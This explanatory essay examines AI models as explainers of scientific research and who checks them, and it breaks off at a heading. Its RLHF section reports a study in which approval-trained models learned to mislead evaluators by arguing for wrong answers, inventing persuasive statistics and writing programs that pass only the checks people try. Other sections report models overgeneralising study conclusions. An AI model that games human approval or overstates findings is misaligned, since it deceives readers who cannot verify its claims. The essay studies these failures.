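# AI as an explainer of research, and who checks its explanations

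## Who explained research before AI, and who checked it

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text and writes answers, summaries and explanations on request. Many people now use one to find out what researchers have discovered. For example, a family doctor has an 82-year-old patient with heart failure and weak kidneys. A journal has just published a trial of a new drug, and between two appointments the doctor asks a model what the trial means for this patient. The doctor gets a clear, well-organised answer that the drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital, so it is worth considering. But suppose the trial included nobody over 75 and nobody with kidney disease. A specialist in clinical trials with half an hour to read the paper would find this out, but the doctor has only the model's answer, which doesn't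 mention it.

The doctor is an applied user of research, someone who acts on research without specializing in it, as engineers, teachers and officials also do. The model's text is an AI explanation, an account of a research result for someone who did not produce it. The scene lacks a checker, meaning any person, institution or program that compares an explanation with the research and can correct it.

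The case is invented, but the practice is common. In *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the American Medical Association (2026) reported that 39% of the physicians it surveyed used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, more than for any other task. The association's earlier figures, in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, were 13% for 2024 and 6% for 2023.

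### The older chain

People who apply research have nearly always learned about it second- or third-hand. A journal editor sends a researcher's paper to peer reviewers, a few other specialists who judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the data. They work from the manuscript and do not normally repeat the experiment. Their approval covers only the paper, not anything written about it later.

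A press officer at the university then turns the paper into a page or two for journalists. The researcher usually helps, so someone who knows the work sees the text before it goes out, but the researcher also stands to gain from attention. The journalist can read the paper and call an outside scientist, and has to satisfy an editor. A textbook author writes years later, when it is clearer which results have held up, and the publisher may ask academics to read the chapters. Teachers seldom go back to the paper, but they are the only people in the chain who check whether the listener has understood, by asking questions and marking the answers.

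The several checks covered different things, and nobody had the job of comparing the last text in the chain with the first. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes journalists who must produce more copy in less time and who routinely reuse press releases, "often without sufficient checks".

### What the press-release studies found

Researchers have measured one part of this chain with some care, from the paper through the press office to the newspaper. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They used each paper as the baseline and looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more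 direct advice to the reader, a stronger causal claim from a study that had only found a correlation, and a conclusion about people from work on animals, cells or simulations. They ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks low, saying that it "might increase" the risk ranks higher, and saying that it increases the risk ranks at the top. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it ranked above its paper.

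Of the press releases to which each test applied, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% the causal claim and 36% the relevance to humans. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release kept to the paper. Most of the exaggeration was already in the releases from academics and their press offices, although journalists are usually blamed for sensationalising science.

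Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study on 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. This time, two researchers independently coded every item.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of release | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a release that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
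| Advice to readers | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The two rounds gave almost the same results for causal claims but different results for advice, a difference Bratton and colleagues attribute partly to their own measure. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a sensible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it. Because the paper contains no such warning, the addition counts as an exaggeration under the coding rule. The advice figures are therefore the weakest of the three in both the original study and the repeat.

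Neither study can prove that the press release caused the exaggeration in the news, since a researcher may have told the reporter the same thing by telephone. Copying is still the likelier explanation, given how journalists work. Sumner and colleagues also warn that their counts are probably too low, because they use the journal paper as the baseline and many papers already exaggerate before a press officer sees them. They cite earlier work on "spin" in reports of randomised trials, which included 41 news stories. Only four cases of spin in the news had no counterpart in the journal abstract, so an explainer can mislead even when it reproduces an abstract perfectly.

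It is unclear whether universities get more news coverage by exaggerating in their press releases. Neither British study found a significant difference in coverage between releases that exaggerated and those that did not. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues summarise, found the same close link between release and news, but the exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

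People in the chain seem to respond to scrutiny. Animal-to-human claims fell from 36% to 21% after British universities promised to be open about animal research in their press releases. Before that, some may have written "people" to avoid disclosing that the research was on mice. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported a decline in causal claims as well. The timing is consistent with the idea that criticism helped, but doesn't prove it. The Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings* quotes Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes on bad science, arguing that journals should publish letters about misrepresentations in a press release just as they do about the paper itself.

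Human explanations of research were never fully checked, and where researchers have looked, between a fifth and a half of the texts went beyond their source. That range is the standard for judging AI explanations. However, it comes from health news from British universities, so it is not a reliable guide to the error rate of textbooks or teachers.

### Four things that "explains better" can mean

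People who say that a model explains research better or worse than a scientist does may have any of four qualities in mind: how easy the text is to read, how well readers comprehend it, how faithful it is to the source, and how well it shows what is uncertain. Comprehension here means how many questions about the research readers can answer correctly, which differs from how well they feel they have understood it.

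A careful sentence about the doctor's imaginary trial might read: "Among adults aged 40 to 75 with heart failure and healthy kidneys, those on the drug had 18% fewer hospital admissions in a year than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 3% to 31%)." The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. A plainer sentence would be: "The drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital." This is far easier to read, and a reader will remember it. But it overgeneralises by stating the finding for more people than the trial covered, and its reader, if asked, would wrongly say that the drug had been tried on patients of 82. A reader who skips the ages and has never met a confidence interval may misunderstand the careful sentence too.

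An explanation can also be faithful to a study and still leave out its uncertainty. "Admissions fell by 18%" is true to the trial but omits that the real effect might be very small. Expressing the doubt in the wording does not always help. Adams and colleagues, in work that Bratton and colleagues describe, found that readers did not consistently distinguish a statement that one thing "is associated with" another from a statement that it "might" cause it, although scientists choose between those phrases with care.

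An explanation can be readable, faithful and candid about doubt while giving up only some precision. One could write, for example, "The drug probably cuts hospital admissions, perhaps by a little and perhaps by a third, but nobody has tested it on people over 75 or with kidney disease." To write that sentence, the writer has to know what the trial left out.

In *Generative AI in SciComm* (2026), Apeksha Srivastava, a doctoral student in science communication, compared NASA's description of black holes, as huge concentrations of matter in very tiny spaces, with an answer from ChatGPT, which likened a black hole to "a super-powerful vacuum cleaner". Her 12-year-old cousin liked the vacuum cleaner and seemed to get the general idea. ChatGPT's answer is easier to read, and a child's interest is valuable, but the answer is less faithful because black holes do not suck matter in. If a black hole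 of the same mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in its orbit. The answer also describes black holes as forming when a star collapses, without mentioning that astronomers have long argued over how the giant ones at the centres of galaxies began. The boy liked the explanation, but someone would have to ask him questions about it to find out how well he understood it.

### How a model arrives at an explanation

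A model can produce an account of a study in three ways, and the finished text often looks the same whichever it used.

An AI model can write about research from its training alone. During training, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict the next piece of text, and in doing so it absorbs a great deal of what people have written about science. It does not keep a library of papers to consult. When someone asks about a famous trial, the model draws on the many accounts in its training text, including press releases and news stories, along with any exaggerations they contained. When someone asks about a trial from last week, the model has no accounts to draw on, but it may still write something plausible.

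The model can also work from an abstract. Many products let it search the web and then add the text of the pages it finds to its input. If the journal charges for access, that text may be only the abstract. An abstract gives the main result in a few hundred words, but it may well leave out the list of excluded patients, the side effects and the change of plan halfway through, all of which the doctor needed.

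Sometimes the model has the full paper instead, because the user uploaded it or the journal is open access. The exclusions are then part of the text it works from, but it may leave them out of its answer. Researchers have measured how often such summaries go wrong.

An AI model can answer the same question differently on different days, or for two doctors who ask it on the same day. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the model assigns "reduces" a probability of 50% after "the drug" and "may reduce" 30%, some users will get the firm version and others the cautious one. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the two answers grow further apart. Answers can also differ because a search returns different pages, the question is worded slightly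 differently, an earlier exchange is still in the model's input, or the company has released a new version. This variation makes AI explanations harder to check than a newspaper article, because thousands of people read the same article and any of them can challenge it, while an AI explanation may have only one reader.

### How many people ask

AI companies' own records show how widely people use chatbots to find information. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion and finds that the most common use outside work is "asking", which means seeking information and clarification. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The United Nations University's summary of that study, *What over 2.5 billion daily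 messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, reports that tutoring accounts for about a tenth of all messages and that the share seeking information grew from 14% to 24%.

Schoolwork is a large part of this. According to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), prompts about classwork and homework in the United States peak at more than 460 million messages a week and stay above 180 million a week in summer. Worldwide, people hold up to 70 million conversations a week in which they test their own knowledge. OpenAI sells the product, and it counts messages rather than pupils, who can each send dozens in an evening, so these figures measure volume better than they measure how many people learn anything.

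Surveys differ on how many US adults use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% said they ever use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, while 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain most of the gap between the two surveys, since use is unlikely to have grown that much in one spring. A third survey, described in Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), found weekly use of 49% in the United States.

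Simon and two colleagues surveyed people in nine countries and found that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. They also found that 24% had used it for "researching a topic", which could mean choosing a holiday or asking about a clinical trial. None of these general surveys asks specifically about scientific research. The closest figure is the American Medical Association's 39%, which covers only one profession.

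Users mostly think well of what they get from AI. In Pew's survey, 28% of US adults said that chatbots make them better informed and 5% said less informed, with non-users left out of both groups. Rainie and Anderson found that most users were positive and credited the models with helping them learn new things, though 39% said they were growing too dependent on them for answers. Simon reports that 75% of people who had used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. But people seldom used AI for its reliability. While 64% said a main reason for using it was to get a faster and easier answer, 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources.

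## Why a convincing explanation is hard for its reader to judge

People who trust an AI answer without checking it are not necessarily careless, since everyone relies on experts whose work they cannot judge. Philosophers have long argued about when that is reasonable, but they had human experts in mind, so only some of their advice carries over to models.

### Good reasons to believe without evidence

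In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but he won't live long enough to look into them all. If it were rational to believe only what one had evidence for, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig finds absurd.

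He concludes that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that an expert does. These reasons are about the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A patient who learns that a cardiologist has studied a drug has learned whom to listen to, but the evidence for the drug hasn't changed. However many people rely on one another in this way, at least one of them must have the actual evidence.

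Laypeople usually cannot do or evaluate an expert's research, and may not even understand it. Hardwig therefore thinks that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because insisting on doing so about everything would lead to cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only experts can tell whether it is a good one. A layperson who asks a second expert about the first then depends on both. Specialists are in the same position outside their own field. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

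An AI model that explains a drug trial did not run the trial. In Hardwig's chain, it is like a family doctor who reports what the cardiologists think, so its user needs some reason to believe that it reports the research faithfully. Readers can often find out whether a human expert has spent years on the subject, but they often cannot tell whether a model worked from the full paper, the abstract or neither.

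### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig calls the layperson's trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it can be better informed. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and must choose between them without time to become an expert. The novice might consider each side's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people have judged the two (including through credentials), what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

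Goldman doubts that a novice watching two experts debate can judge most of their arguments directly, since only a specialist can tell whether the premises are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing the subject well.

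Fluency is some evidence that an explanation is right, as long as knowledgeable people explain things more fluently than ignorant ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the explanations a reader meets are right, and that 80% of the right ones are fluent but only 30% of the wrong ones are. Out of 100 explanations, 56 are then right and fluent, and 9 are wrong and fluent. A fluent explanation is right 56 times out of 65, or 86% of the time, while a halting one is right only 40% of the time. Now suppose a model writes all 100, with 70 still right, and makes every one fluent. A fluent explanation is then right only 70% of the time, and fluency no longer helps the reader tell right from wrong.

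The reader in this example can no longer use fluency to help spot wrong explanations, although the explanations are no worse on average. If the model were right 95% of the time, the reader would do better to believe everything it wrote than to believe only the fluent explanations in the old mixture. The danger is greatest for readers who still trust fluent explanations as much as they did when fluency was a sign of accuracy.

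A user can still benefit from a model's arguments by asking for claims that a non-specialist can check. A family doctor may be unable to judge a trial's statistics but can open the paper and see whether it included anyone over 75. A model will also answer as many follow-up questions as the doctor wants to ask, which few cardiologists would do, but the doctor still has to think to ask about age.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they have copied one another. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers: a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers. He proves the point with probabilities. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. Reading the upright bar as "given that", the weight of X's opinion is the ratio

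P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

When the novice hears that Y agrees, this ratio is multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If Y follows X regardless of the truth, the two probabilities in the second ratio are equal, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement changes nothing. For example, suppose each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts out undecided. One expert's support raises the probability of the claim to 80%. A second expert who judges independently raises it to 94%, but one who merely copies the first leaves it at 80%.

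In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something. Coady also argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might count for something because a person who compared several experts before choosing one to follow has done some checking, and the choice is a little evidence in that expert's favour.

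Asking the same model twice provides little independent confirmation, because both answers come from the same training, even if the wording differs. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, and a web search may lead both to the same exaggerated press release. Their agreement should therefore count for less than that of two specialists who have each read the trial. Disagreement is more useful. If two models contradict each other about whether a trial included patients over 75, at least one of them is wrong, and a doctor reading their answers knows to check.

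Credentials work for people because a doctor who has passed the examinations has usually also learned many things the examiners did not ask about. We can't assume the same of a model. It may answer medical examination questions very well and still summarize a study without mentioning which patients were excluded. The company may also replace it with a new version a few months later. The closest thing to a credential is a published test of the same version on the user's specific task.

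A novice can more easily find out about a source's interests. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. An AI model has no career to advance, and the company behind it seldom has a stake in a particular heart drug. This gives the model an advantage over researchers and press officers who gain from attention to their own work, although it may still repeat their exaggerations. But its maker wants users to like the answers and come back, and this interest affects answers on every subject.

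Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes judge these records because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can tell whether it works after the repair.

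An engineer who asks a model how to fix the air conditioning will soon know whether the advice was good, but a doctor who asks about a drug trial may never find out whether the model described it correctly. If the patient gets worse, the drug may have failed or the patient may have got worse anyway, and neither outcome shows whether the explanation was accurate. Individual users therefore seldom learn how reliable a model's explanations of research are. Researchers can measure this for them by having a model explain hundreds of papers and comparing each explanation with its source, which is far easier than testing a human expert in the same way.

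Some philosophers doubt that novices can judge even human experts this way. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts does not reliably give a novice a better-justified view. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". A reader who cannot judge a model is therefore not much worse off than one choosing between two professors who disagree, except that the professors' degrees, manner and independence from each other are more informative.

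### Why people feel they have understood

Readers could partly compensate for this if they knew when a subject was beyond their understanding, but experiments suggest that they often do not. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood how 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers, work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated themselves on every item. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

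People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their studies, participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts.

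Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" The person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Participants who read the question that way may have answered honestly about using a zip. But readers of research can also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing why it works. A doctor who knows how to prescribe a drug may think they also know why the trial's result should hold for a particular patient.

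People also feel that they understand something better when they hear that somebody else understands it. In the first experiment of *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of a piece of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they had read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they had read that scientists did not. Their ratings of how well they could explain it rose by a similar amount. Reading that experts understand something seems to raise people's ratings of themselves slightly, even though it gives them none of the experts' knowledge.

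Plain language makes explanations more convincing to non-experts. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer and colleagues gave non-experts texts that argued for causal claims about medical questions. One version used many technical terms and the other replaced them with familiar words, but both dealt with the same complex issue, which took expertise to judge. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more, felt surer of their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews a decade of such studies and reports that in several others, non-experts also found easy texts more credible and felt more confident deciding for themselves.

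Simple texts are still worth writing because they help people understand research and bring it to readers who would otherwise get none of it. Some of the extra confidence readers gain from these texts may be justified, if they have learned more. But replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" makes a sentence easier to read without making the trial behind it any easier to evaluate. An AI model can simplify any paper this way within seconds, and the reader may no longer feel the difficulty that would have sent them to a specialist.

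The effect is older than AI. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, which concerns videos made by people, suggests that learners who understand what they can observe assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. A good teacher can correct this by asking the learner to explain it back, much as Rozenblit and Keil did, and a user can ask a model to do the same.

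### Illusions of understanding among scientists

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply this psychology to researchers. They describe several roles scientists hope to give AI. The closest to an explainer is the "Oracle", a tool that searches, evaluates and summarises a literature too large for anyone to read. They expect scientists to trust such tools because the tools seem objective and tireless, and they cite evidence that people trust AI more under heavy workloads and outside their own field. Applied users often work under both conditions.

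Messeri and Crockett warn of three illusions. A scientist may overestimate how deeply they understand something that an AI tool has explained or predicted. A field may believe it is exploring every testable idea when it is exploring only those that suit AI tools. And scientists may think that a tool's output reflects no point of view, or all of them, when it reflects the tool's training data and developers. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. If thousands of researchers rely on similar summaries of the literature, they may all miss the same thing.

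In their view, more accurate models would not solve the problem, because the illusion is in how well people think they understand. A scientist can still mistake reading a perfect summary for understanding the evidence. They consider the risk low when people use AI for work they could do themselves, such as writing code in a language they know.

Their article is an argument built on earlier experiments, many of them about people and search engines, and it does not measure whether science has narrowed. It also needs a comparison with scientists who work without AI. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (the psychologist from the zip experiments) supply one in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), though not as a reply. They argue that scientists nearly always understand less than they think, even when the subject is as familiar as fitting a straight line to data. In the 1690s, someone asked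 Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave was faulty and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different cases.

If, as Hardwig argues, it is often rational to rely on experts without understanding their evidence, an applied user may need only a shallow understanding of a true result. The doctor can prescribe well without knowing how the drug acts on the heart, so a more accurate model would help even if the illusion of understanding remained. Shallow understanding becomes dangerous when a case differs from those in the study, because the doctor then has to know why the result held to judge whether it still does. Researchers usually face such cases, so Messeri and Crockett's warning applies more strongly to them.

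### Training on approval

Companies have commonly trained their models in a way that could make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This works well when people can recognise a good answer. When they can't, an answer that only looks right gets as high a rating as a correct one, so training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

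In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can make a model misleading when nobody intends it to. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters each, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

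For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

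| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They still used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder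 to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was what the training rewarded. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as it can with much code and mathematics. This is harder for an account of a clinical trial, because someone must first decide what a faithful account would include.

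The percentages come from small, early models and hurried evaluators, so they do not show how often a current product misleads its users. The evaluators were also better placed than many readers of AI explanations, since they had the source in front of them and were paid to find mistakes. The pressure that Wen and colleagues identified remains wherever a developer rewards a model for winning approval from people who cannot see its errors.

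### Weaker checking and fewer errors

Readers who catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes don't necessarily end up with more false beliefs, because that also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. The share of explanations with an uncaught error is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches. Researchers have measured how often people catch errors.

Suppose 10% of human explanations are wrong and people catch half of the errors. That leaves 5% wrong and uncaught. Now suppose a model is wrong only 4% of the time, but so convincingly that people catch just 15% of its errors. That leaves 3.4%, so readers of the model's explanations are misled less often, even though the checking is much weaker. In this example, any model with an error rate below 5% would have fewer uncaught errors than the human explainers even if nobody checked it. At an error rate of 6%,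 with 15% still caught, 5.1% would get through, which is slightly worse than the human explainers.

The total number of uncaught errors can still rise, because an AI explanation costs almost nothing and people ask for more of them. If readers used to get 1,000 human explanations and now get 3,000 from the model, the number with an uncaught error rises from 50 to 102. At these rates, the total grows once people read about one and a half times as many explanations as before. But they also get 2,898 explanations that are right or that somebody has corrected, compared with 950 before, and many of the extra ones go to people who would otherwise have had none. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the errors are about, since a single wrong dose can kill a patient while a hundred wrong ideas about black holes do little harm.

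## Comparisons of AI accounts with the research they describe

Researchers measure how faithful AI explanations are by asking a model to summarise a published paper and then coding both texts, which means sorting their claims into categories fixed in advance. A coder might record whom a result covers, whether it is stated as a finding of one study or as a general truth, and whether the text includes a recommendation. The coder counts an overgeneralisation when the summary's claim is broader than the paper's, and an omission when the summary leaves out a side effect reported in the paper.

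A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide gives a typical example. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, summarized this by describing dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the 26-week duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds the word "safe", which is not in the researchers' conclusion. A doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to consider that a drug can work better than a placebo but less well than drugs already in use, or that 26 weeks is too short to reveal many long-term harms.

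### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) took this example from 4,900 summaries they collected from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length reports of clinical studies.

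Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a study's conclusion. It may turn a statement about the patients in the study into a generic, which is a claim about a whole category without "some" or "most", such as "parental warmth is protective". It may change the past tense to the present, so that a drug that "lowered" blood pressure "lowers" it. Or it may turn a finding into a recommendation. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed.

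Some abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted those from the count. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45 percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts: a plain one, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

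| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
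| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |

*Excess of broad conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts, in percentage points.*

The three worst models had an excess of 26 to 73 points, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The errors mostly made conclusions broader. With a plain request, the six newer models made a conclusion narrower than the original in only 2% to 5% of cases.

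Asking for accuracy made summaries worse for five of the six models that received all three requests, and it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A user who asked for accuracy in early 2025 would usually have got a less faithful summary and probably trusted it more.

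Several newer models also did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human approval is the cause, since people who rate answers may prefer a confident, widely applicable statement to a hedged one. This fits what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on approval, but nobody has tested the explanation by retraining the ten models. Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next word, also mattered. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most probable word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a common higher setting. Most chat products do not let the user change the temperature.

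Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in the experts'. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would correspond to about 55 of 100 AI summaries, which is less than three times as many. The ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 to about 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee left the Claude models out of this comparison.

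*Journal Watch* is a high standard because it is written by specialists who are not selling a product or seeking press coverage. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers may exaggerate more. Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration in about a third of press releases, but they counted different things, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to judge whether models or press offices are more faithful to the research.

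The coding scheme also counts each overgeneralised summary once, whether the change is mild or serious. In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many cardiologists would accept that sentence. In another, doctors found that surgeons could perform an operation on the leg veins safely and successfully, and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". An operation can be performed successfully without curing the patient, so this error could affect a decision. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the original text had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

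Scientists also draw broad conclusions when their journals allow it. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical abstracts. The models therefore had little room to overgeneralise the science abstracts, and the high rates of overgeneralisation come from medicine, where researchers are most careful about how broadly they state their conclusions.

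These percentages describe ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which are now out of date. More capable models often did worse on this measure, so later models have not necessarily solved the problem by being more capable. It is encouraging that some companies' models already kept close to their source, which shows that overgeneralising is not inherent to the technology.

### How different readers take a general claim

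A broad statement does less harm if readers already know its limits. A cardiologist who reads that statins reduce heart attacks may take this to mean "in the kinds of patients who took part in the trials", and the author may have expected that. Other readers may not know that the statement has limits.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and rated, on five-point scales, how widely each applied and how credible it was. Some conclusions were generics, some were in the past tense, and some were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

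When rating how widely the generics applied, psychologists scored them 0.32 of a point lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers scored them 0.48 lower. The models gave the highest ratings, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 of a point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility more than a point higher.

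Participants then chose the best wording for an imaginary result. Among the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time, in one case explaining that hedging "can dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly made the same choice as the people.

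These ratings come from a questionnaire rather than from summaries, so they do not prove why models write generics. The differences between human groups are also modest, at less than half a point on a five-point scale. But they mean that when a model drops a restriction, the readers most likely to put it back are specialists, who need the summary least. Across all participants, conclusions in the past tense seemed slightly more credible than generics, so an explainer can keep to what happened in the study without losing the reader's trust.

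### When the abstract is bolder than the paper

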